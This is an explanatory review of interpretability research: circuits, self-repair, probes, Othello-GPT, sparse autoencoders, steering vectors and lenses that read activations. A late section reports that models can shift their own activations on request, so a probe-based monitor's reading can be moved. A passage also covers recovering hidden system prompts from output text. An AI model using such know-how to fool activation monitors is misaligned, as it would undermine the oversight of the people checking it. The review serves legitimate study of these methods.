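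Explanations of what a network does can also be non-identifiable. Researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of a network's parts that together produce a behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour with zero error, and a single circuit could fit several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network's computation perfectly when tested by intervention.

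### Several parts that can do one job

Suppose a network gives an answer if either part A or part B is active, and both normally are. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so someone who tests one part at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though removing both stops the network from giving the answer. The reverse test is more informative here, because restoring either part after removing both brings the answer back.

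In a well-studied example, GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, units that each run their own attention calculation, do most of the copying of the name to the output. When researchers remove these "name movers", other heads take over the copying. Earlier work had identified eight such backups.

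*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares ways of finding the eight heads. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored 0.603, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing each head's behavior before and after removing the three name movers scored 0.941, but this method requires knowing which heads to remove first. Without that knowledge, a researcher might have to try combinations, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 487,344 possible groups of three.

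This kind of compensation is called self-repair. If a head adds 2 points to a token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, later parts of the model have made up the other 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair for many heads in later layers, across model sizes and families, though the repair was imperfect.

It is less clear that the model has backup components that stay idle until needed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition it measured already exists in the intact model. On this view, some heads constantly push against the name movers, so removing a name mover also weakens the push against it. All seven heads that followed the paper's proposed law in the GPT-2 circuit were opposing heads of this kind. Earlier work had traced part of self-repair to layer normalisation, which rescales the whole vector and so increases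 the effect of the remaining contributions. Either mechanism can make an important head look unimportant when a researcher removes it.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that genuine alternatives are common on inputs where a model is unsure of its answer and less common where it is confident. It also reports that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other inputs, which is a reason for caution about the tests themselves.

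*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices of method and found that circuit-level explanations did not stay consistent. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so redundancy in the model cannot fully explain why they differed. Removing parts in groups helps with redundancy, but only repeating an analysis with different methods shows whether its result depends on the method.

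### What the text gives away

Many users see only a model's text. Control engineers call a system observable if its outputs are enough to determine its internal state. In *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025) conclude that two different sequences of internal states cannot produce the same text in a standard transformer if the observer sees the whole context and the model feeds only text tokens back into itself.

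At step t, the model computes activations y(t) = φ(x(t)) from the tokens x(t) in its context window. It then chooses a token u(t) = π(y(t)), adds it to the context and, if the window is full, drops the oldest token. The next step therefore needs only the text in the window. The key-value cache doesn't change this, because the model computes it from the same tokens. An observer who missed the original prompt will still know the full context once the model has produced enough tokens to fill the window.

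An observer who has the text also needs the weights to compute the activations by running the same tokens through φ. This gives them an exact copy of the activations, but they still have to solve the problems of superposition and arbitrary axes.

The guarantee fails if there is a hidden system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the provider places before the user's message. An earlier version of the paper, *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024), tests this with 100 hidden prompts of one token each. The models generated up to 100 tokens, always using the most likely next token. The largest group of hidden prompts that led to identical text made up 35% of the total for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B, a larger model.

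A single random token is a weak instruction that may often change the activations too little to affect the text, so we can infer little from these figures about the long system prompts of commercial models. Users can also improve their chances by choosing what to ask. In a test on GPT-2 with 1,000 hidden prompts, an optimised user prompt reduced the largest group to 1%.

Observability can also fail if a model feeds back continuous vectors instead of tokens, as in some forms of latent reasoning. Liu and colleagues prove that some models of this type have states that nobody can reconstruct from the output, though a particular model might still be observable.

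Recovering text from activations is easier than many researchers assumed. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. They treat the squared distance between the two activation vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is smooth enough (real-analytic) that it must be zero either for all weights or only on a set with no volume. They can construct weights that separate the two prompts, so the function isn't zero for all weights. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the set where it is zero, and any finite number of ordinary training steps keeps that probability at zero.

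The proof does not cover models with rounded weights or non-smooth activation functions such as ReLU, but billions of comparisons in six language models found no collisions. An accompanying algorithm recovers the exact prompt by trying candidate tokens at each position until the activations match. It requires the model's weights and the activations at every position in one layer.

In principle, a model's final state contains every property of its prompt, and a sufficiently powerful decoder could extract any of them. Li and colleagues therefore allow only simple readouts.

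Activations can still reveal things that the output does not, though often less than a probe's score suggests. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) studies probes that predict the quality of a model's decisions. Across 14 models, an average of 60.3% of the signal disappeared after the researchers controlled for the model's confidence, which is visible in its output probabilities. The remaining signal depended on the model's design. In the Pythia family, training erased this signal in models with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer, but it recovered in another configuration.

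### Do models converge on the same structure?

Inspection would be easier if different networks developed the same internal structure, because researchers could apply what they learned from one model to the next. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts this convergence as models grow, even between image and text models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" and notes that similarity between models correlates strongly with their performance.

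How similar two models appear depends largely on the measure used. One approach is to give both models the same inputs and compare which inputs each model places close together. If six of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the overlap is 0.6. Measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compare the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shuffled the inputs to estimate how similar two unrelated representations would look by chance. It found that larger models and comparisons across many layers can inflate similarity scores, according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026). After correction, CKA largely stopped rising with scale, but neighbour overlap still rose. As models grew, their representations increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours,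 but not in how far apart those inputs were.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that applying the correction to the highest score across many layers can itself remove the CKA trend. They consider global convergence an open question.

Training may not be the source of all the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes much of the convergence between language models to shared architecture. Models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 after training. In trained models, the convergence was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

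*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that a claim of convergence also has to specify which differences to ignore. If any linear map between two models is allowed, almost any two models can appear to match on a small test. For example, a linear map on 4,000-dimensional vectors can usually send 1,000 of them to any targets. Conversely, Shi, Li and colleagues describe how two networks with identical features can look dissimilar because they store those features at different angles.

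The best-supported form of convergence between models is agreement about which items are neighbours. This agreement could help researchers match concepts between models, but they can't identify from it which direction represents a concept or which circuit uses it.

There is less evidence that large models have cleaner linear features than small ones. The idea is plausible, because random directions in a space of width m have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. One of Elhage and colleagues' working definitions even describes a feature as something that a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron.

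The closest measurement in Shi, Li and colleagues' review comes from a study of open language models. The models' loss fell with width m roughly as 1/m^0.91, close to the 1/m that a toy model of superposition predicts. But the study measured overlap between features only in the output layer, treating each token as a feature. A wider network might also store more features, in which case each one would be no easier to read.

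## What can a probe recover from activations, and does steering confirm it?

With enough labelled examples, a researcher who can record a model's activations can train a probe to detect a feature, even if the feature has no neuron of its own. The researcher can then change the activations to test whether the model uses that feature.

### How to train a linear probe

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling front-page newspaper headlines from other headlines.

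To train such a probe, a researcher runs the language model on each headline and records the activation vector h at one layer, at the last token. By then the model has processed the whole headline. Each vector gets the label y = 1 if the headline was on the front page and y = 0 if it was not. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where w is a list of weights, b is a single number and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as the probability that y = 1. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels, but leaves the language model as it is.

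The researcher then tests the probe on headlines that were not in its training data. This is essential because, with fewer examples than numbers in the activation vector, a linear probe can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly, even random ones. Kantamneni and colleagues also used separate validation data to choose settings such as the penalty on large weights, so that they did not tune these settings to the test set. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

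### Control tasks

Even on held-out data, a probe that labels words may succeed by memorising each word's usual label, because most words in the test set also appear in the training set. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they assign each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and use that tag for every occurrence of the word, so "dog" might be a preposition throughout. These tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe can learn them only by memorising a tag for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

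Suppose a probe gets 97% of the real tags right and 80% of the random tags in the control task. Its selectivity is 97 − 80 = 17 percentage points. The probe is good at memorising, so its 97% is weaker evidence about the activations than the same score from a probe that gets only 60% on the control task. A selectivity of 17 points does not mean that only 17 points of the probe's accuracy are genuine.

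Hewitt and Liang's results for the first layer of ELMo, the 2018 language model, show how much the type of probe matters:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it can memorise nearly all the random ones. Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. The linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). This may be because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

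*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so a lookup table is the ideal solution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That is too strong given these objections, but selectivity remains useful for comparing probes on the same activations.

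### Othello-GPT

The board game Othello gave researchers a cleaner test, because they could compute the correct answer for every position. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore determines the board, but working out the board from the list takes some calculation.

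In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model saw only sequences of move names such as "E3" and was given neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. The researchers also picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate was still 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

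They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. On an untrained copy of the network, the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong, barely better than a linear probe on that copy, so most of its success came from what the network had learned.

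To check whether the network used this information, the researchers changed the activations until the probe reported a different board. If x is an activation vector, B′ is the board with one disc changed and L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′, each step of the edit is

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x,

where α sets the size of the step. This is the usual way of training a network, except that it adjusts the activations and leaves all the weights alone. The researchers had to repeat the edit at several layers. In one case, the disc they had changed at one layer was back to its original colour at the next.

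After the edit, they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or wrongly included move as an error. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edit worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, where the average was 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the board representation was nonlinear. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear one by labelling each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" or "white". This raised the accuracy of a linear probe from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported almost the same figures.

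The change of labels matters because the players alternate. A direction that means "mine" indicates a black disc on black's turns and a white disc on white's turns. A linear probe would have to reverse its weights after every move to recover the colour, but its weights are fixed. A nonlinear probe can recover it by combining the "mine" direction with information about whose turn it is. A poor score from a linear probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong labels.

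With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board just by adding a vector at each layer. Changing a disc's colour this way led to an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and removing a disc led to 0.02, compared with 2.73. The board doesn't fully explain the network's behaviour, though. In the second half of a game, they often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect that the network also has simpler rules for positions with few empty squares. Edits to the board still worked late in the game, so these rules probably operate alongside the board representation.

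### Information that a model contains but does not use

A probe can recover information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model's activation vector is (a, b) and its output is 2a. If b encodes the language of the prompt, a probe can read the language perfectly, but changing b never affects the output. Large models have plenty of room for such unused information. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last token's activations almost surely preserve the whole prompt, including details that don't affect the answer.

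A causal intervention tests whether the model uses the information a probe recovers. The researcher changes an internal value, lets the model finish its calculation, and compares the new output with the original. The replacement can be zero, the value from a run on another input (patching), or the old value plus a chosen vector (steering). In the most convincing experiments, the researcher predicts a specific result in advance. For example, changing a disc in Othello changes which moves are legal, and random damage to a model's activations would be very unlikely to make it output exactly the new set of legal moves.

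Interventions can also mislead. If removing a component has no effect, another part of the model may have compensated, as happened with GPT-2's name movers. If adding a direction has an effect, the altered activations may be unlike any the model produces by itself, so the experiment shows what the direction can do but not necessarily what it normally does.

A probe's weights may also be the wrong vector to add when steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) note in *Steering LLMs?* that the weights that best detect a signal may reflect other things too. Suppose the activations are (s + n, n), where s is the property of interest and n is unrelated. The best linear probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first gives s exactly. But the network stores s along (1, 0), so adding (1, −1) would also change the second number, which the network may need for another purpose.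 If n has the same average with and without the property, the difference between the two classes' average activations gives the correct direction, (1, 0).

### Several routes to one variable

A probe can find a variable without showing how the model obtained it. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) separates three questions about models trained to predict an environment: whether the training signals contain enough information to identify a variable (reachability), whether a simple probe can recover the variable from the trained model's state (admission), and which of several available routes carries it (assignment).

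A variable can be recoverable from the data without being in the model's state. In one simulated environment, a hidden coefficient affected the relation between successive frames. A linear readout of those relations explained 81% of the coefficient's variance, but no probe could recover it from the state of a model trained only to predict what came next. Tracking the coefficient would have reduced that model's training loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis also trained the model to predict the coefficient, a probe on its state explained 78% of the variance in one run. In another run, the model memorised the training examples until Vakalis gave the extra task ten times as much weight.

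To study assignment, Vakalis built an environment whose hidden parameter a model could learn either from individual frames or from how the environment responded to actions over time. Models given only one source learned the parameter, whichever source it was. One might expect a model given both to rely on the source whose absence would increase the training loss more. Vakalis chose one setting in which that source was the frames and another in which it was the responses over time.

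Vakalis then replaced one source at a time with data from a different episode and checked whether the probe could still recover the parameter. The frames supplied the parameter in both settings and in every training run. These replacements were needed to identify the source, because a probe on the unaltered model would have shown only that the parameter was present, and the loss comparison would have suggested the wrong source in one of the settings.

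In a related experiment with another type of model, the responses over time slightly improved the model's predictions, even though a linear probe could recover nothing from those responses. A failed probe therefore does not prove that information is absent. Chance can also affect the outcome. In one setting, 9 of 20 training runs with the same design, data and training time crossed the probe's threshold. These were small models in artificial environments, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere, but one clear counterexample shows that the loss comparison is not a reliable rule.

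### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher can train a probe only for a property that they have thought of and can label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for features without labels. An SAE turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature strengths z, then rebuilds x from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the basic version, training minimises

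‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the strengths in z),

so the SAE has to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping most features switched off.

Suppose the decoder has learned the three directions from the earlier account of superposition, which lie 120° apart in a plane. If the biases are zero and x is twice the first direction, the strengths (2, 0, 0) rebuild x exactly. So do (3, 1, 1), because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The penalty is 2λ for the first set and 5λ for the second, so it favours the simpler first set. It also makes the strength slightly too low. With λ = 0.2, the sum of the penalty and the reconstruction error is lowest at a strength of 1.9, because lowering the strength from 2 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Some newer SAEs limit the number of active features directly, which removes this pressure to underestimate strengths.

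Real SAEs are much larger. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes some with 73,728 features, trained on one layer of a small language model. Roughly 80 to 320 of those features were active at a time. To name a feature, researchers usually look at the texts that activate it most, and they often have another language model write the description.

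If SAE features match the concepts in a model, a probe that reads them should need fewer examples than one that reads raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by training linear probes on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score, once from five ordinary types of probe and once from those five plus SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks when it was an option, but the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

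SAE probes did not help when examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other, and they did not beat a plain linear probe when some labels were wrong. They often did worse than a plain probe when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example when they were in another language. In two such cases, removing features that seemed irrelevant to the task improved the results, which suggests that the SAE probes had relied partly on accidental patterns in the training data.

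Some other studies report good classification results with SAE features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that these findings need not conflict, because the studies combine information across tokens in different ways and compare SAEs with different baselines. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, SAE probes that used several tokens looked better than plain probes at first, but the advantage shrank once the plain probes could also use several tokens.

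Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the right features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

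On a real language model, where the true features are unknown, SAEs with some weights kept at or near their random starting values scored 0.87 on feature interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. One of these versions is less random than it sounds, because each feature direction could turn by up to 37° during training. That is enough for a random direction to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a true feature, whereas two random directions in the model's activation space have a similarity close to zero. The result is stronger evidence against the benchmarks than against SAEs.

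### How to make a steering vector

Probes and SAEs both supply directions that a researcher can add to activations, but the most common recipe for steering uses only averages. To steer a model toward honesty, for example, a researcher might take the question "Is the sky often blue?" and append the honest answer "Yes" in one run and the dishonest answer "No" in another. The researcher records the activations a⁺ and a⁻ at the answer token and repeats this for N questions. The steering vector is the mean difference,

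s = (1/N) · Σ(aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻).

While the model generates text, a program adds λs to the residual stream at the same layer, where λ sets the strength. If the average activations are (3, 1) for honest answers and (1, 2) for dishonest ones, then s = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). With λ = 0.5, adding λs changes an activation of (1, 1) to (2, 0.5).

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes an earlier method that built a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. Using many pairs makes the vector depend less on the wording of any one pair. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that vectors built from 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples varied widely, while those built from 200 to 500 were nearly identical.

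A stable vector can still have inconsistent effects. Braun and colleagues made vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2, a 2023 language model, and measured whether each one made the intended answer more likely relative to the alternative. The average effect was positive, but on about a third of the test questions the vector made the intended answer relatively less likely. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least.

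Steering worked best when the differences between individual pairs pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations overlapped little along the steering vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) pursues the same idea with several measures of how well the groups separate. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats steering failures as information about where a concept does not correspond to one fixed direction. The concept may depend on context, overlap with other concepts or have a nonlinear form.

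Successful steering does not identify a unique representation. Braun and colleagues collected activations using seven prompt formats and obtained vectors that performed about equally well, but the cosine similarity between vectors made from the same examples in different formats ranged from 0.86 down to 0.07 (nearly orthogonal). A researcher who had tried only one format might have concluded that the resulting vector was the model's representation of the behaviour.

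### Side effects and controls

Steering can also change things that a researcher wants to leave alone. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two versions of the language model Gemma 2. They measured how clearly the output expressed each of 500 target concepts, along with changes in fluency, knowledge, mathematical ability, bias and refusal of harmful requests. (They used only 50 of the concepts for the more expensive tests.)

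Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. In both models, no activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects overall. Methods that trained their vectors tended to do better than those that only averaged activations. With prompts in other languages, the target concepts usually still appeared, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

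Steering does have one advantage over prompting, which is that λ can be varied continuously, and some values express a concept more strongly than the prompt did. Yang and colleagues tested small models from 2024, and steering may compare differently with prompting in larger ones.

SAE features once looked especially weak for steering, partly because researchers chose the wrong features. To steer with an SAE, a program sets one feature to a fixed strength, decodes the altered feature activations and adds back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Jørgensen and Hansen chose features by comparing each feature's activity with the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, and checked that the features could influence the output. With a separate strength for each feature, their steering came close to LoRA fine-tuning on a standard benchmark, but prompting still did better.

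Steering helps confirm a probe only if the effect comes from the direction's supposed meaning, since pushing activations far enough in almost any direction changes a model's output. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore compares each steering vector with several controls: a vector of the same length, a vector made from the same examples with shuffled labels, and a vector that disturbs the model's output on unrelated text by the same amount. *SteerCheck* (2026) also uses controls matched by their effect on unrelated text. These comparisons serve the same purpose as control tasks for probes. If a shuffled-label vector makes a model seem just as honest as the original vector does, the experiment has not shown that the original represents honesty.

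### How fine-tuning shifts concepts

The mean-difference method can also compare two versions of a model. In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (ICCV 2025), Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues used it to study models that process both images and text. They fine-tuned one such model, LLaVA, to focus more on places, colours or sentiments, and examined how its internal concepts changed.

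They took images whose captions contained a given word, such as "bus", and recorded one residual-stream vector per image. They sorted these vectors into 20 clusters and treated the centre of each cluster as a concept. To interpret a concept, they looked at the images that matched it best and at the vocabulary words closest to it, using a technique that the next section explains. After fine-tuning on places, some bus concepts changed little, while others gained new words such as "district" and "crossing".

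The researchers then ran the same images through the original and the fine-tuned model. If image m gives the vectors aₘ and bₘ, the shift for concept k is the average of bₘ − aₘ over the images in its cluster. Adding this shift to the original concept uₖ gives

uₖ′ = uₖ + αΔₖ.

With α = 1, most shifted concepts had more words in common with their fine-tuned counterparts than the original concepts did. The match was partial, and it was better when the individual images had moved in similar directions (the correlation was 0.65 for the colour model), much as Braun and colleagues found for steering vectors. The test shows that simple addition can reproduce much of the concepts' movement, but not that the original model would then behave like the fine-tuned one.

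Khayatan and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to two groups of examples in a single model to change its behaviour. A vector from "yes" answers to "no" answers changed 828 answers from "yes" to "no". Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 90.8% to 69.0%, as expected when many of the correct answers are "yes", while accuracy on other types of question fell by about two points. They applied this vector at the last layer, where it acts almost directly on the choice of words, so we can learn little from the result about how the model arrives at an answer.

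Steering with a separate vector for each concept was often more effective than using one vector for all of them. In LLaVA, a single vector made 232 of 794 captions with gendered words gender-neutral, while separate vectors made 632 neutral. Separate vectors were less successful in Qwen2-VL, where they changed 300 of 926 captions. In that model, a vector based on the difference between safe and unsafe responses reduced harmful answers from 45 to 5 on 100 test prompts.

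### Can a model change its own activations on request?

In the experiments so far, researchers changed the activations from outside. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, tested whether a prompt could get a model to change its own activations. They borrowed the idea from neurofeedback, in which people see a live measurement of their brain activity and try to raise or lower it.

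The researchers first trained a linear probe to distinguish moral from immoral behaviour in short first-person descriptions. They then put up to 256 sentences in a prompt and labelled each with 0 or 1, depending on where the model's own activations for that sentence fell along the probe's direction. For comparison, they made other prompts whose labels came from the principal components of the activations. Three tasks followed:

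- In the reporting task, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence.
- In the explicit control task, it had to write a sentence whose activations would match a given label.
- In the implicit control task, the researchers supplied an unrelated sentence and instructed the model to shift its activations toward a given label while processing it.

Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models succeeded at all three tasks to some degree, and did better with more examples. They could report and control the moral direction more easily than the principal components, and the components that explained more of the variation were easier than the others. Control was usually stronger in larger models and deeper layers. In the explicit task, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model sometimes pushed its activations beyond their normal range. Implicit control was much weaker, and close to zero in early layers.

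A model can produce these results without observing its own activations. The labels largely follow the content of the sentences, so a model can learn from the examples that 1 goes with moral behaviour and then write a moral sentence. In implicit control the sentence is fixed, so the model can't do this, but attention can still carry the influence of the instruction and examples into later activations without any self-monitoring. The researchers do not claim that the experiments reveal abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt.

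Whatever the mechanism, a prompt can change a probe's reading, in some cases even when the text being processed stays the same. This matters for anyone who uses a probe to monitor a model. Li, Xiong and colleagues suggest that monitors rely on directions that are harder for models to control. This may be difficult in practice, because the directions with a clear meaning, which a monitor would most need, were among the easiest to control.

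## Can a model's activations be translated into words?

Probes and steering vectors need labelled examples, and someone has to name the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. But a language model already has a vocabulary that can serve as a long list of labels, and a procedure for scoring every token in it. Several methods use one or both to describe activations without labels chosen in advance.

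### The logit lens

After its last layer, a transformer rescales the residual-stream vector (written "norm" below) and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, the unembedding, to get a score for each token. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, does the same to the vector h_ℓ at an earlier layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ)).

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These show which token the model would favour if the layers after ℓ added nothing. Khayatan and colleagues used this kind of readout to find words for their bus concepts.

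*J-Space* (2026) applied the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with the number of legs, the model must first identify the animal as a spider. In lower layers, the lens gave tentative continuations such as "been" and "not". The words "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

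The logit lens often fails in early layers because it assumes that every layer stores information in the same directions as the last one. Suppose the final readout uses the first number in a vector as the score for "general" and the second as the score for "spider". If an early layer stores the idea of a spider as (1, 0), and later layers turn this into (0, 1), the logit lens will decode the early vector as "general".

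The tuned lens is meant to fix this by training a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output. But it can predict the output so well that it hides the model's intermediate steps. On a prompt whose answer, "red", depended on first identifying Mars, the lens gave "red" from the early layers onward.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) measure how later layers transform a vector instead of training a map to predict the answer. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

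Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from a derivative. If someone slightly changes the vector h_ℓ,t at layer ℓ and position t, the final vectors at that position and at later ones change too. The Jacobian ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t is the matrix of these effects. The researchers average this matrix over positions t, over all positions t′ from t onward, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

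The readout is then

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ)).

If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. In the spider example, J_ℓ would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1) before the readout, so the readout would give "spider".

Averaging removes most of what is specific to one prompt and leaves the model's general tendency to produce a word, now or later. For example, raising a "France" direction makes "Paris" more likely when the prompt is about capitals, and "French" when it is about languages. Suppose this adds 5 points to the score for "Paris" in one prompt out of 100 and nothing in the others, but adds 1 point to "France" in all of them. The averages are 0.05 for "Paris" and 1 for "France", so the lens associates the direction with "France". The lens may therefore miss a representation that affects the output only in rare circumstances.

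On the Gemma prompt, the Jacobian lens ranked "Spiders" first at layers 22–24, before the word appeared in the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt for which they knew the unspoken intermediate concept. The Jacobian lens recovered it most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. As few as 10 prompts were enough for it to beat the other lenses. It was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token, as expected of a method that averages away the current context.

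### Swapping two concepts

The rows of W_U·J_ℓ give one direction per token, so a researcher can use the lens to edit activations as well as read them. To exchange a source concept for a target, Gurnee and colleagues put the two lens vectors into a matrix V, compute the activation's coordinates c along them, exchange the two coordinates (σ), and add the difference back:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h.

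V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the right coordinates even when the two directions are not perpendicular. If an activation has coordinates 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", the swap changes them to 0.5 and 3 and leaves everything outside those two directions the same.

When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, but after the swap from spider to ant, it answers 6. On 50 such two-step questions, with swap targets chosen at random from the same category, the new answer became the top-ranked answer in 54% of trials on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

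The "spider" vector might already contain some of "8", in which case the swap would replace the answer directly. To check, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect in earlier layers, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

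A single edit can also change the answers to several kinds of question. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The full test had 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Swaps produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout, so researchers can partly predict from the readout whether an edit will work.

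### How much of a concept the lens can read

There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so combinations of lens vectors can usually reproduce any activation. To isolate the readable part, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few lens vectors, typically up to 25, and only positive amounts of each. They use the term J-space for the set of points these combinations can reach. An activation's readable part is the point in the J-space closest to it. These readable parts account for less than 10% of the variance in activations.

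For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a direction for each intermediate concept from average activations, without using the lens. They then split each direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held roughly 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when the researchers also held the concept's lens coordinates at their normal values, so most of its effect had passed through the J-space in later layers.

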